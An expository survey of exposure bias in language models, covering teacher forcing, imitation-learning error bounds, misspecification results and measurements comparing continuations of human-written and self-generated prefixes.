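# Exposure bias and transfer from human-written prefixes to self-generated contexts

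## What is exposure bias, and where do human-written prefixes enter training?

Exposure bias is a loss of quality in a language model's output that arises because the model learned to continue text by other writers, mostly people, but in use has to continue its own. The term dates from 2015, when researchers were training small recurrent networks to translate sentences and caption images. Researchers still disagree about how much exposure bias matters. Some hold it responsible for much of the repetition and incoherence in machine-written text, while others have measured it and found little. The disagreement matters in practice because several current training methods differ mainly in who writes the text that the model continues while it learns.

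### How a language model writes

A language model takes a text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark). To write, a computer picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. Once "all" is added, the model gives "the" 0.77. The text that the model continues at each step is the *prefix*, which consists of the prompt and the part of the answer already written. The model never revises earlier tokens, so each token it produces stays in the prefix for every later one.

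Sampling can add odd tokens to the prefix. Each very unlikely token is rarely sampled, but there are so many of them that even a good model occasionally produces one.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained summarization models on 123,169 Reddit posts, each with a "TL;DR", a short summary by the person who wrote the post. In one post, a 20-year-old man asks for tips before a first date at the beach. His own summary begins "First date after 3 years in a relationship", while the summary by a model with 6.7 billion parameters begins "Going on a date with a girl I met a few days ago". Chang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) later used the same data in *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* and had their models write 53 tokens per summary, enough room for any of the human summaries, which are 24 to 48 tokens long.

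Suppose the first 20 of those 53 tokens are already written and the model has to write the other 33. If we count each word and each punctuation mark as one token (real systems split text a little differently), the poster's first 20 tokens end at "What to bring with", and the model's own first 20 end at "going to the beach. What". The poster's opening is a *human-written prefix*, and the model's own opening is a *self-generated prefix*. For this post, exposure bias is any drop in the quality of the last 33 tokens that occurs because the model is continuing its own opening after training prepared it for openings written by people.

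### Teacher forcing

Human-written prefixes enter through the most common way of training a language model, next-token prediction. The training program walks through the poster's summary one position at a time. At each position it gives the model the post and the poster's true words so far, and adjusts the model to put more probability on the poster's next word. After "What to bring with" that word is "me". If the model puts most of its probability on "for", the program charges it for the shortfall on "me", discards "for", and goes on to the next position with "me" in the prefix. Jurafsky and Martin call this practice of always supplying the correct history *teacher forcing*. With x for the post, w₁ … w_T for the person's tokens and π for the probabilities that the model gives, the quantity to make small is

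L = −(1/T) · Σₜ log π(wₜ | x, w₁ … wₜ₋₁).

In use, the model computes the same function, π(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), but each y is a token it produced itself instead of a human-written w. If the model had learned to imitate people perfectly, this would make no difference, because its own openings would be as typical of human writing as those written by people. Exposure bias can exist only to the extent that the model imitates people imperfectly, as every real model does.

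Training usually has three stages. The first two, pretraining on huge amounts of text and supervised fine-tuning on instructions paired with good responses, use teacher forcing. The third trains the model on people's preferences, often with reinforcement learning, and much of the literature on exposure bias shares that field's vocabulary. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) apply these terms to language models in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*. The model is a *policy*, a rule that gives a probability to each next token after each prefix. The prefix is the state, the next token is the action, and an action only makes the state one token longer. Letting the policy write is a *rollout*, and the number of tokens in a full answer is the *horizon*, H, which is 53 in the example. In these terms, teacher forcing is behaviour cloning, where a machine learns a task from a record of what an expert did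 and never tries the task during training.

Reinforcement learning does let the policy try, and then grades the attempt. For summaries the grade usually comes from a *reward model*, a second network which Stiennon and colleagues trained on people's choices between two summaries of the same post. It gives one number for the whole summary and nothing for the individual tokens. Training then raises the probability of rollouts that score well. Left alone, a policy may come to exploit mistakes in the reward model, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns, so the usual objective charges it for drifting away from a *reference model*, the supervised fine-tuned model from which it started:

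R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

Here r is the reward model's score for summary y of post x, and β sets the price of drifting. The charge also keeps the policy's summaries similar to the ones on which the reward model trained, where its scores are most trustworthy. (The reference model has nothing to do with the "reference summary", which is the literature's name for the summary that a person wrote.)

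### Where the term comes from

*Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) described the problem before it was called exposure bias. A network that picks a wrong word can end up in a situation that training never covered, and the first mistake then leads to more. The paper's remedy is to choose at random, for each token during training, whether the network receives the true previous word or its own guess, with guesses becoming more frequent as training goes on. On a standard set of captioned images, this raised BLEU-4, a measure of overlap with human captions, from 28.8 to 30.6. Using random words instead of the guesses also raised the score, to 29.2, so some of the gain probably came from noise of any kind. Feeding the network only its own guesses from the start lowered the score to 11.2. Later that year, *Sequence Level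 Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) introduced the name exposure bias. It also pointed out a flaw in scheduled sampling, which keeps the human sentence as the target even after the network has departed from it. If the human sentence is "I took a long walk" and the network has so far produced "I took a walk", the target for the next word is "walk" again. The paper credited the idea of training a model on its own predictions to two earlier lines of work, a 2009 algorithm called SEARN and research from 2011 on machines that learn by copying an expert.

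### Three ways of training, three sources of prefixes

A finding about exposure bias under one training method may not hold under another. Three methods differ in who wrote the prefix. The table compares them at the point where the model has a 24-token prefix of the beach summary and is about to produce token 25.

| Training method | Who wrote the 24 tokens, in training | What the model learns from | Who wrote them, in use |
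|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token training on human text | The poster, all 24 | The poster's next token | The model |
| Reinforcement learning from a stored prefix | The poster 20, the model 4 | The reward model's score for the finished summary | The model |
| Distillation on the student's own text | The model, all 24 | A stronger model's probabilities at each prefix | The model |

With next-token training the mismatch is total. The model never continues its own text until somebody uses it.

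Ordinary reinforcement learning has no such mismatch, because each rollout starts from the post alone and the policy writes every token. In Chang and colleagues' method, *dataset reset*, the policy receives the post and the opening of a stored summary, cut at a random place, and writes the rest. People wrote the stored summaries used in the experiments. The mathematical analysis instead assumes that the stored text comes from the reference model, which is much closer to the policy than a human writer is, and this difference affects what the guarantee covers. In both cases, the policy continues its own tokens during training, as it will in use, but those tokens follow an opening it did not write. If the cut always came at token 20, training would never reward or penalise the policy for its own first 20 tokens, which it has to write in use.

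In distillation, a smaller *student* model learns from a stronger *teacher*. In on-policy distillation, the version in the table, the student writes a full answer and the teacher assigns a probability to each token, given the student's preceding text. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, the student treated a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as plain arithmetic and got it wrong. The teacher's probabilities penalised the tokens that began each wrong turn but barely penalised the wrong final answer, which was predictable from what the student had already written. This method trains the student on the same kind of prefixes it meets in use, but it moves the mismatch to the teacher, which has to grade text it would not have produced. In *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, Song and Zheng (2026) warn that even a capable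 teacher can mislead after a flawed student prefix. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) counts this as a second exposure bias, separate from the student's.

An older form of distillation trains the student on answers that the teacher wrote. Nobody would call those prefixes human-written, yet the student is in the same position as a model that learned from the poster's summary. Thinking Machines Lab compares it to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose moves are excellent and whose positions a novice will rarely reach. So the distinction that counts is whether the model in training wrote the text itself (*on-policy*) or somebody or something else did (*off-policy*). Human text is the most common case of the latter. Song and Zheng put the point in one formula, here slightly simplified:

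L = E over prefixes s written by μ of [ D( q(· | s), π(· | s) ) ].

D measures the disagreement between the target probabilities q and the model's probabilities π after a prefix s, and μ is the source of the prefixes. Exposure bias concerns only μ, which can be chosen independently of D and q.

### Two claims in one

Teacher forcing trains a model on human-written prefixes, but during generation the model continues prefixes it wrote itself. Ranzato and colleagues called this mismatch "exposure bias". Researchers agree that the mismatch exists but disagree about the harm it does. *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) separates two claims in the usual account of that harm. The first is that unfamiliar prefixes lower the quality of what follows, and the second is that this loss of quality grows along the text, so that it is larger at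 token 50 than at token 25.

Both claims can be tested on the Reddit example by having one model write tokens 21 to 53 twice, once after the poster's opening and once after its own. If the continuation of its own opening is reliably worse, the first claim holds. If the gap widens with the length of the opening when the test is repeated with the cut at token 10 or token 40, the second claim holds as well. The measure from He and colleagues uses the same comparison, dividing quality after human-written prefixes by quality after self-generated ones. A ratio clearly above 1 supports the first claim, and a ratio that rises with prefix length supports the second.

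The first claim can be true without the second. A model might do slightly worse on its own text at every token without the gap growing, in which case the total damage is proportional to the length of the answer. The second claim also requires that one flawed token make the next more likely to be flawed (*compounding error*). It fails if the model has enough *self-recovery*, the ability to return to good text after a bad stretch. Theory can address how fast errors could accumulate in the worst case, but how fast they actually do has to be measured.

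Comparing a model's continuations of human-written and self-generated prefixes doesn't separate the effect of familiarity from the effect of quality. A human-written prefix is familiar to a model trained on human text, but it isn't necessarily better than the model's own, and for a strong model it may well be worse. When Stiennon and colleagues had people rate summaries from 1 to 7, 23 percent of the human-written ones received a perfect overall score, compared with 20 percent of those from a 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model and 45 percent of those from a model of the same size after reinforcement learning. If a continuation improves after a human-written prefix, the experimenter still has to find out whether familiarity or quality helped.

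The other complication is that remedies for exposure bias tend to change more than the prefixes. Ranzato and colleagues listed two defects of next-token training. Models train on human-written prefixes but generate from their own, and the training grades single words when users care about whole texts. Their algorithm addressed both defects at once, so its gains over teacher forcing could have come from either change. Seven years later, Arora and colleagues criticized the remedies proposed by then on the same grounds. Those remedies improved task scores, but their inventors had not shown that a reduction in exposure bias was the reason.

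## Does theory say that errors must pile up after next-token training?

Research on behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to copy an expert, gives a mathematical form to the idea that one bad token leads to many more. Suppose the expert is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in the same situation. At each step, the cloned policy deviates from the expert's action with a small probability e. A run has H steps, each worth at most one point. Suppose also that the policy earns nothing for the rest of the run after its first deviation.

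The first deviation comes at step t with probability e(1 − e)ᵗ⁻¹, and it costs the policy up to H − t + 1 points. Adding this up over all steps gives

shortfall ≤ H·e + (H − 1)·e(1 − e) + … + 1·e(1 − e)ᴴ⁻¹ ≤ min(H, e·H²).

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved the quadratic bound, and the informal argument above comes from Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*. (A similar H² appears in bounds for reinforcement learning that starts from an expert's states.)

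With e = 0.001 and H = 100, the bound is min(100, 10), or 10 points out of 100, and the sum is 4.9. A policy that got back on track right after each deviation would lose only 0.1 points. Doubling the run to 200 steps raises the sum to 18.8, almost four times as much. So a policy that agrees with the expert 99.9 percent of the time can lose about 5 percent of the points on a 100-step task and about 9 percent on a 200-step task.

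This is an upper limit, and it assumes that the policy never recovers. Ross and Bagnell constructed a task on which a policy with error rate e does lose about e·H² points, but Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behaviour cloning learns that task perfectly from a single demonstration. The example shows that a policy with error rate e can lose this many points, but it doesn't show that training would produce such a policy.

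Rajaraman and colleagues filled that gap by proving that for any learner with N demonstrations, there is a task with |S| possible situations on which the learner falls short by at least a constant times |S|·H²/N. This lower bound holds even if the learner can practise for N runs and ask the expert what to do along the way. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) gives the intuition. At each step the learner has a chance of about |S|/N of landing in a situation where it never saw the expert act. The chance that this has happened by step t is about |S|·t/N, and from then on the learner loses a point per step. With a thousand demonstrations for each situation, the chance per step is 0.001, as in the example.

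A learner that knows in advance how each action changes the situation can plan how to recover from a mistake, which reduces the factor H² to H^1.5. This helps little in applying the bounds to text, even though the effect of each token is known, since it is simply added to the end of the prefix. Old tokens stay in the prefix, so the model can never return to the prefix it would have had without the mistake. The number of situations, |S|, would also have to include every possible prefix. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion prefixes of length two, so bounds that count situations become useless within a few tokens, and a theory for language models has to count something else.

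### Next-token training as matching whole answers

The quadratic argument bounds the damage that a given e can do, but it doesn't account for how large e will be after training, which is where next-token training has an advantage.

The teacher-forcing loss already includes the accumulation of errors described in the quadratic argument. The probability that a model, writing on its own from the prompt, produces exactly a given answer is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token after the true preceding text. The negative logarithm of this product is the teacher-forcing loss before division by the number of tokens. So the model with the lowest loss is the one most likely to write the training answers on its own, which statisticians call maximum likelihood. In the example, a model that gives each of 100 correct tokens a probability of 0.999 has a summed loss of 0.100, and its chance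 of writing all 100 tokens without a deviation is exp(−0.100) = 0.905.

The same holds when the source of the text is random, as people are. Write P* for the source's distribution over whole answers and P_π for the model's. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is the average, over answers from the source, of log[P*(y)/P_π(y)], and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, build on an exact identity:

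KL(P*, P_π) = Σₜ E over prefixes s written by the source of [ KL( π*(· | s), π(· | s) ) ].

The left side compares whole answers, including those the model writes by itself, while the right side uses only the source's prefixes. Minimising the teacher-forcing loss minimises the right side, and therefore the left. Training does not strictly need self-generated prefixes to bring the model's own output closer to human text.

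How close it gets depends on the amount of data. Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra proved a guarantee in 2024 that does not depend on the length of the answer. Their theorem is the starting point for Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. It uses the squared Hellinger distance,

D² = Σ over answers y of ( √P_π(y) − √P*(y) )²,

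which is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no answer in common. Suppose training picks the most likely model from a finite set Π of candidates, given n independent answers from the source, and suppose the source itself is in the set. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen model satisfies

D² ≤ 2·log(|Π|/δ)/n.

The proof starts with a candidate π at squared distance D² from the source P*. For an answer y drawn from the source, the average of √(P_π(y)/P*(y)) is 1 − D²/2, by the definition of D². The n training answers are independent, so the product of their n values has average (1 − D²/2)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−n·D²/2). Training can prefer the candidate to the source only if the candidate makes the data at least as probable, in which case the product is at least 1. The chance of that is no larger than the product's average. With |Π| candidates, the chance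 that training picks any one at a squared distance of D² or more is at most |Π|·exp(−n·D²/2), and setting this equal to δ gives the bound. The proof does not use the answer's length, because it treats each answer as a single draw.

For any way of grading whole answers from 0 to 1, the model's average grade is at most the distance D below the source's. With a million candidates, 100,000 training answers and δ = 0.05, D² is at most 0.00034 and D at most 0.018, whether the answers are 50 tokens long or 5,000.

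### How both bounds can be true

One theorem has H² in its bound and another has no H at all, partly because they use different scales. In the quadratic bound, each step is worth one point, so the total at stake grows with H, whereas in the Hellinger bound the whole answer is scored between 0 and 1. Dividing the quadratic bound by H puts it on the same scale and turns e·H² into e·H, which is 0.1 in the example.

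The remaining H comes from holding e fixed while answers get longer. Under the conditions of the 2024 theorem, e does not stay fixed, because the data limit the chance of a deviation anywhere in the answer. With a deterministic source and the numbers above, that chance is at most 0.034 percent. This allows an average error rate of about 3 in a million per token over 100 tokens, and about 3 in ten million over 1,000 tokens.

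This requires the model to reuse what it learns at one position at all the others, as language models do by applying the same parameters everywhere. If each position had its own set of candidates, the total number of candidates would multiply with every position, so log |Π| would grow in proportion to H and the bound would regain its second factor of H. The lower bound of Rajaraman and colleagues covers this case, since it lets the expert's choice in a given situation differ from one step to the next. For a policy stored as a table with an entry for every situation and step, and a score of one point per step, the Hellinger bound is a constant times H²·|S|/n times the logarithm of the number of actions, which agrees with their result where the two overlap.

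The theorem has other limits. It counts n in whole answers, so for a fixed number of tokens, doubling the answer length halves n and doubles the bound. It also assumes clean demonstrations. According to *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026), cloning a noisy expert can need a number of demonstrations that grows exponentially with H.

It also suits discrete actions such as tokens much better than continuous ones such as steering angles. A copied angle almost never matches the expert's exactly, so the Hellinger distance stays large even when the copy is good. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) rules out this kind of analysis for continuous control for this reason. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors in continuous control can grow exponentially with the horizon,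 even in stable systems. Arguments about language models that rely on the example of a car drifting off the road should account for this difference.

### When no candidate matches the source

Of these conditions, language models are least likely to meet *realizability*, which requires the source to be among the candidates. If it isn't, the class of models is *misspecified*. Rohatgi and colleagues mention two ways this happens, when a model of limited size imitates the text of the whole internet or when a small student imitates a stronger teacher.

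Let m be the squared Hellinger distance between the source and the best candidate. No training method that has to pick a candidate can do better than m. What one can hope for is a guarantee of the form

D² ≤ C·m + (a term that vanishes as n grows).

C is the *approximation factor*. If C is a small constant, training finds a model about as good as the best one available. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that for next-token training C can be of order H. If the best available model is at distance m, training may return one at a distance of order m·H, even with more data, up to the point where the distance can't get much larger.

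A small example, adapted from their proof, shows how this happens. The vocabulary has two tokens, a and b. The source answers almost every prompt with a string of a's, but it answers one rare kind of prompt, 1 in 1,000, with a string of b's. Candidate model A copies the source perfectly except on the rare prompts, where it chooses each token at random, with a and b equally likely. Candidate model B copies the source perfectly except on a fixed quarter of the prompts, where it gets the first token wrong one time in five.

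| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that differ from the source's | 0.1% | 5% |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 0.002 | 0.053 |
| Average summed loss, 10-token answers | 0.007 | 0.056 |
| Average summed loss, 100-token answers | 0.069 | 0.056 |

Model A is better at both 10 and 100 tokens. Next-token training picks model A at 10 tokens, but at 100 tokens training picks model B, which fails fifty times as often. The switch comes at 81 tokens. In the original proof, the prompts on which the worse model fails become more common as the answer length H grows, so the gap between the two models widens.

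Teacher forcing makes model A look so bad. Writing alone on a rare prompt, model A would probably depart from the source's string of b's within a token or two. The answer would then be wrong, and later errors couldn't make it worse. But in training, model A gets the human-written prefix at every position, and each of the 100 positions adds another log 2 ≈ 0.69 to the loss. Most of that loss comes from prefixes that model A would almost never write.

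Model B's only mistake is in the first token, and the rest of its answer is exactly as the source would have written it. This differs from the mechanism that Ross and Bagnell analysed, in which early errors lead to later ones. Model B's loss of quality arises during training, which chooses between candidates by their performance on prefixes they would not produce. Comparing its continuations after human-written and self-generated prefixes would not reveal the problem, because its later tokens are all correct.

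For ordinary next-token training, how large the factor can get also depends on W, the largest possible ratio of the source's probability for a token to the model's (2 in the case above). Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the factor is at most roughly H·log W. If W has no cap, the factor can be infinite, because a single token to which the model gives zero probability makes the loss infinite. In distillation, where the teacher's probabilities are available, mixing a tiny share of them into the student's before taking the logarithm removes the dependence on W but not on H.

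### Why a better objective does not help

A second theorem by Rohatgi and colleagues limits what a different loss function can achieve. It applies to any method that chooses how the model predicts token 1, then token 2, and so on, with full knowledge of the source up to each position but not beyond. If the positions do not share parameters, this includes every objective that adds up a separate loss for each token. For any such method, there is a source on which the approximation factor is at least of order H.

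The penalty comes entirely from committing early. A method with access to the whole source would pick the best candidate. A method that goes position by position may choose a first token that looks as good as any other but turns out to be wrong given the source's later tokens.

In the construction behind the theorem, the best candidate is at a distance of 2⁻ᴴ from the source. For H = 100 that is about 10⁻³⁰, and even a hundred times that distance would be unnoticeable. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether a stronger construction exists. The result therefore rules out a general guarantee for next-token objectives but doesn't show that they all do noticeable harm. The argument for noticeable harm relies on the ordinary log loss, where the two-model example has realistic numbers. The theorem's models also differ from real language models in having separate parameters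 for each position.

The data contain enough information to avoid the penalty. A statistical method called the ρ-estimator reduces the approximation factor to a constant, and it loses nothing when the source is among the candidates. For each pair of models and each training answer, it takes the ratio of the probabilities that the two models give to the whole answer and converts it into a score between −1 and 1, where lower is better. It then picks the model whose highest total score against any other candidate is lowest. In the two-model case, model A's score against model B is 1 on a rare prompt, where the log loss would have added 69. On the quarter of prompts where model B is unreliable, model A's score is −0.056. The average over all prompts is 0.001 − 0.014 = −0.013, so the method correctly picks model A.

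This is trivial to compute for two candidates. For a neural network, it means searching for parameters that do well against every other setting of the parameters, and each comparison uses the probability of a complete answer. Rohatgi and colleagues show that the difficulty isn't specific to this method. They study autoregressive linear models, which are simplified language models with fixed features, where training only adjusts the weights that combine them. Next-token training is fast for these models, but no fast algorithm can push the approximation factor much below a power of H unless a problem that cryptographers assume to be hard turns out to be easy.

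That problem is *learning parity with noise*. The task is to find a secret subset of positions in a string of bits, given many random strings, each labeled with whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even. Some of the labels are wrong. Rohatgi and colleagues encode this problem in the text to be learned and spread the parity information over H tokens, so that each token on its own looks almost random. An algorithm with a small approximation factor could solve the problem.

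The proof does not rule out factors such as the square root of H, and there is some evidence that a partial improvement is possible. When the vocabulary has only two tokens, an algorithm that learns blocks of K tokens at a time reduces the factor to about H/K, though its running time grows steeply with K.

### Does the penalty depend on how one measures it?

Xu and colleagues argue that the factor H is an artefact of the Hellinger distance. Next-token training minimises KL divergence, so they measure the gap to the best candidate in KL as well. The approximation factor is then barely above 1 for answers of any length. H appears instead in the error from limited data, which grows in proportion to H. They prove that this growth is unavoidable, but a dependence on H is less harmful here because more data reduces this error but not the approximation factor.

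Their theorem is correct, and it holds in the two-model case. Measured in KL, model B is closer to the source than model A (0.056 against 0.069), and training favors model B, yet model B fails fifty times as often. Xu and colleagues use KL to bound the shortfall on graded answers by √(KL/2). The bound is 0.19 for model A and 0.17 for model B, while the true shortfalls are 0.001 and 0.05. Both bounds hold, but they don't show which model is better. Changing the measure to KL therefore does not remove the problem for someone who cares about grades on whole answers. The change is easier to justify for someone who cares about the probabilities themselves, such as a researcher who uses the model to estimate how likely a text is.

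Some experimental evidence also supports the view that misspecification is what matters. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports that the shortfall of behaviour cloning grew strongly with the horizon, over a range of 50 to 450 steps, in partly observable tasks with simulated bodies such as a walker, a humanoid and a dog. Foster, Block and Misra had found little growth in similar tasks when the policy class could represent the expert. These results come from two separate sets of experiments, and controlling simulated bodies is very different from generating text, but the difference is in the direction the theorems would lead one to expect.

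### Whether the model can represent the source

Applying any of this to pretraining is difficult, because the distance between whole texts grows quickly with length. Suppose a model is very close to human writing, with a squared Hellinger distance of 0.01 for the next token after every prefix. Over 1,000 tokens, the distance between whole texts is then 1.99 out of a maximum of 2. If m is that large, a bound of C·m rules out almost nothing, even for C = 1. Rohatgi and colleagues ask whether there is a more natural way to define misspecification for language models.

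For shorter answers and narrower sources, the theory's prediction depends on the source and the model being trained. If the stored answers come from the reference model, and the model in training has the same architecture, then the source is among the candidates. With enough answers, next-token training then brings the model's own output close to the source's at any length, so exposure bias does not arise. A small student that learns from a much stronger teacher has no such guarantee, and its gap to the best possible student may widen as answers get longer. Human text probably lies between these cases. A larger model can represent more of it, but in theory whether errors pile up depends on m, and no theorem gives its value for a particular model and body of text.

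## How large is exposure bias when it is measured?

Theory does not settle how large exposure bias is, and the two main measurements disagree. Both come from small models continuing Wikipedia articles. He, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*, found that a model did 1 to 3 percent worse after its own text than after human text, and that the gap did not grow as the text got longer. Arora and colleagues (2022) reported excess errors of 25 to 70 percent, growing steadily with length.

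The 2021 paper is the published version of the 2019 paper that split the usual account of exposure bias into two claims. The figures for prefixes of 20 to 60 tokens are the same in both versions, and the 2021 version adds prefixes of 100 tokens.

### Switching the prefix

He et al. used teacher forcing to train a 16-layer Transformer-XL, a language model designed for long texts, on a collection of Wikipedia articles known as wiki-103. They then had it continue four kinds of opening, each 120 tokens long. The first was the real opening of an article. The second was 20 real tokens followed by 100 that the model had written. The third was real text with its words in random order, and the fourth was words drawn at random from the vocabulary. If errors compound, the model should have produced nonsense after the scrambled openings.

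When Tianxing He and colleagues gave a language model a scrambled passage about an Australian air force officer, it continued with fluent sentences about a wing commander and his unit's victories. Even after random words, its output had the basic structure of English. They called this ability self-recovery, and they saw no clear difference in quality between the model's continuations of real text and of its own output.

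A continuation can be fluent and still get facts wrong, though. In another of their samples, the prompt was the start of the article on "Angel of Death", a 1986 song by Slayer. In its own 100 tokens, the model placed the song on an invented album from 2004. Continuing from that text, it built on the false date and wrote that the single came out in June 2005 but reached the British charts in March 2005, three months earlier. The model also got facts wrong when it continued the real article, where it made up a compilation album.

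### Two ratios

He and colleagues defined two ratios to quantify the comparison. In both, a value above 1 means the model does worse on its own text.

*EB-M* compares the quality of continuations. A program draws a 20-token prompt from real articles, extends it by a prefix of l tokens that either the article or the model supplies, and has the model write 20 more tokens. Then

EB-M(l) = score of the continuations of human-written prefixes / score of the continuations of self-generated prefixes.

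The scores are standard automatic ones such as BLEU. Here BLEU compares the model's output with 10,000 passages of real Wikipedia text instead of one correct answer, so it measures whether the model's three-word sequences are typical of real articles, but not whether a continuation fits its prefix. The model also generates the 20 scored tokens one after another, so even after a human-written prefix it is soon continuing its own words.

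*EB-C* avoids both problems by looking only at the very next token. With π for the model's probabilities, π* for those of the source, and d for a distance between the two,

EB-C(l) = E over self-generated prefixes s [ d(π(· | s), π*(· | s)) ] / E over source-written prefixes s [ d(π(· | s), π*(· | s)) ].

The numerator and denominator are swapped because d measures error, whereas BLEU measures quality. He et al. used two distances. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all tokens, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint.

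Nobody knows the probabilities that a human writer gives to the next word, so EB-C needs a substitute for the human source. He and colleagues used the 16-layer model as the source, generated a training set from it about as large as the original, and trained a new 4-layer model on that set. The small model ended up far from its source, with a perplexity of 84 on real Wikipedia text against 24 for the source, which left plenty of room for exposure bias to show up. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and a value of 24 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 24 equally likely tokens.)

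| Measure | l = 20 | l = 60 | l = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EB-M, BLEU | 0.998 | 1.001 | 1.003 |
| EB-M, backward BLEU | 1.002 | 1.008 | 1.010 |
| EB-C, total variation | 1.005 | 1.002 | 1.000 |
| EB-C, Jensen–Shannon | 1.019 | 1.011 | 1.009 |
| EB-M, BLEU, shuffled prefix | 1.059 | 1.102 | 1.112 |
| EB-C, Jensen–Shannon, shuffled prefix | 1.885 | 1.886 | 1.926 |

In the first four rows the prefixes are the model's own, and the highest ratio is 1.027, for Jensen–Shannon at 30 tokens. The standard deviations over ten runs are between 0.002 and 0.013, so most of these ratios are hard to tell apart from 1. Backward BLEU, which swaps model text and real text and so measures diversity, is the one score that rises slightly with length, but the loss at 100 tokens is only 1 percent.

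The results for shuffled prefixes show that the ratios can detect damage. Replacing 30 percent of the tokens in a real prefix with random ones also lowered BLEU by about 10 percent. Shuffling affects EB-C much more than EB-M, probably because EB-C scores the first token after the damage, while EB-M averages over 20 tokens, during which the model can recover. He et al. tested recovery directly by letting the model write for a while after a damaged prefix before scoring began. The longer this gap, the closer both ratios came to 1.

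They also ran EB-C on generative adversarial networks trained without teacher forcing. In these, one model generates text and a second is trained to distinguish it from real text. One of them, ScratchGAN, mostly scored below 1, which means it did better on its own prefixes than on the source's. It still wrote worse text than models trained with teacher forcing. A low ratio therefore doesn't show that a model is good. A model that ignores the prefix and draws each word independently would score exactly 1.

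Automatic scores can disagree with readers, so He and colleagues also paid 130 online raters to judge continuations on a scale from 0 to 5. For quality, the raters saw the continuation before the prefix. With prefixes of 20, 40 and 60 tokens, continuations scored 3.74, 3.37 and 3.61 when the prefix was human-written, and 3.72, 3.33 and 3.59 when the model had written it. The differences are about 1 percent, with an uncertainty of about 2 percent. For consistency with the prefix, the gap was about 3 percent at every length, but this may partly reflect the difficulty of being consistent with a prefix that makes little sense. These ratings rule out a large effect at these lengths, but they could not have detected a loss of 1 or 2 percent.

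### What a model with large exposure bias would look like

He et al. constructed a model by hand for which EB-C is large. The texts are two tokens long, the vocabulary is A and B, and the source produces AA, AB, BA and BB equally often. The model starts with A 90% of the time. After A, it chooses A again 90% of the time, while the source does so 50% of the time. After B, its probabilities match the source's.

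The total variation distance is 0.4 after A and 0 after B. The source starts with A half the time, so the average error on its prefixes is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The model starts with A 90 percent of the time, so the average error on its own prefixes is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, which is 1.8 times as large.

They argue that ordinary training is unlikely to produce this model. If it predicts better after B than after A, the training data probably contained more texts starting with B. But then training would also have made the model start with B more often, so it would predict well after most of its own prefixes. If it started with B nine times out of ten, its average error on its own prefixes would be 0.04 and the ratio 0.2. For the ratio to be large, a model has to favor the openings after which it predicts worst.

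The argument is convincing for two tokens, because the training data contain both possible openings many times. After 60 tokens of ordinary prose, almost every prefix is new, whether a person or the model wrote it, so the model's performance depends mainly on how well it generalises from the prefixes it has seen. Schmidt (2019) argues in *Generalization In Generation* that generalisation is the underlying property to address, and proposes to test it by having models write without any prompt. According to He and colleagues, Schmidt offered no way to measure exposure bias, and Yifan Xu and colleagues, who tried to do so in 2019 by comparing a model's performance on training text and on new text, measured generalisation instead. If Schmidt is right, exposure bias and generalisation are hard to separate, because a model's own prefixes are one more kind of new text.

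### Accumulated error

The quadratic argument about behaviour cloning gives a best and a worst case for how errors add up, and Arora and colleagues wanted to find out where a real model falls between the two. They tested the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Their stand-in for the human writer, which they call the oracle, was a GPT-2 trained further on the same Wikipedia collection that He and colleagues used. The tested model received the first 50 tokens of each of 20,000 passages and continued each passage up to a length of 512 tokens.

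The error after a prefix is the KL divergence between the oracle's probabilities for the next token and the model's. Let ε be the average error after human-written prefixes. Add up the errors after the model's own prefixes over l tokens, and the total is the *regret*, R(l). If the model's own prefixes are no harder for it than human ones, the regret is l·ε, and in the worst case it is l²·ε. Arora and colleagues report how far the regret exceeds the minimum:

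excess error = (R(l) − l·ε) / (l·ε).

If the average error is 0.5 after human-written text and 0.7 after the model's own text, the ratio is 1.4, which is the same as an excess error of 40 percent. Apart from the choice of distance and the averaging over all tokens so far, this ratio is EB-C.

The excess grew almost in a straight line with the length of the text. It also depended on how the program picked tokens.

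| Method of picking tokens | Excess error | Repeated four-token sequences | Distinct tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, 5 candidate texts | 70% | 81% | 10,966 |
| Greedy search (always the likeliest token) | 61% | 90% | 7,833 |
| Sampling from the likeliest tokens that together have 94% probability | 49% | 22% | 22,582 |
| Plain sampling | 39% | 19% | 23,729 |
| Sampling from the 100 likeliest tokens | 35% | 17% | 26,251 |
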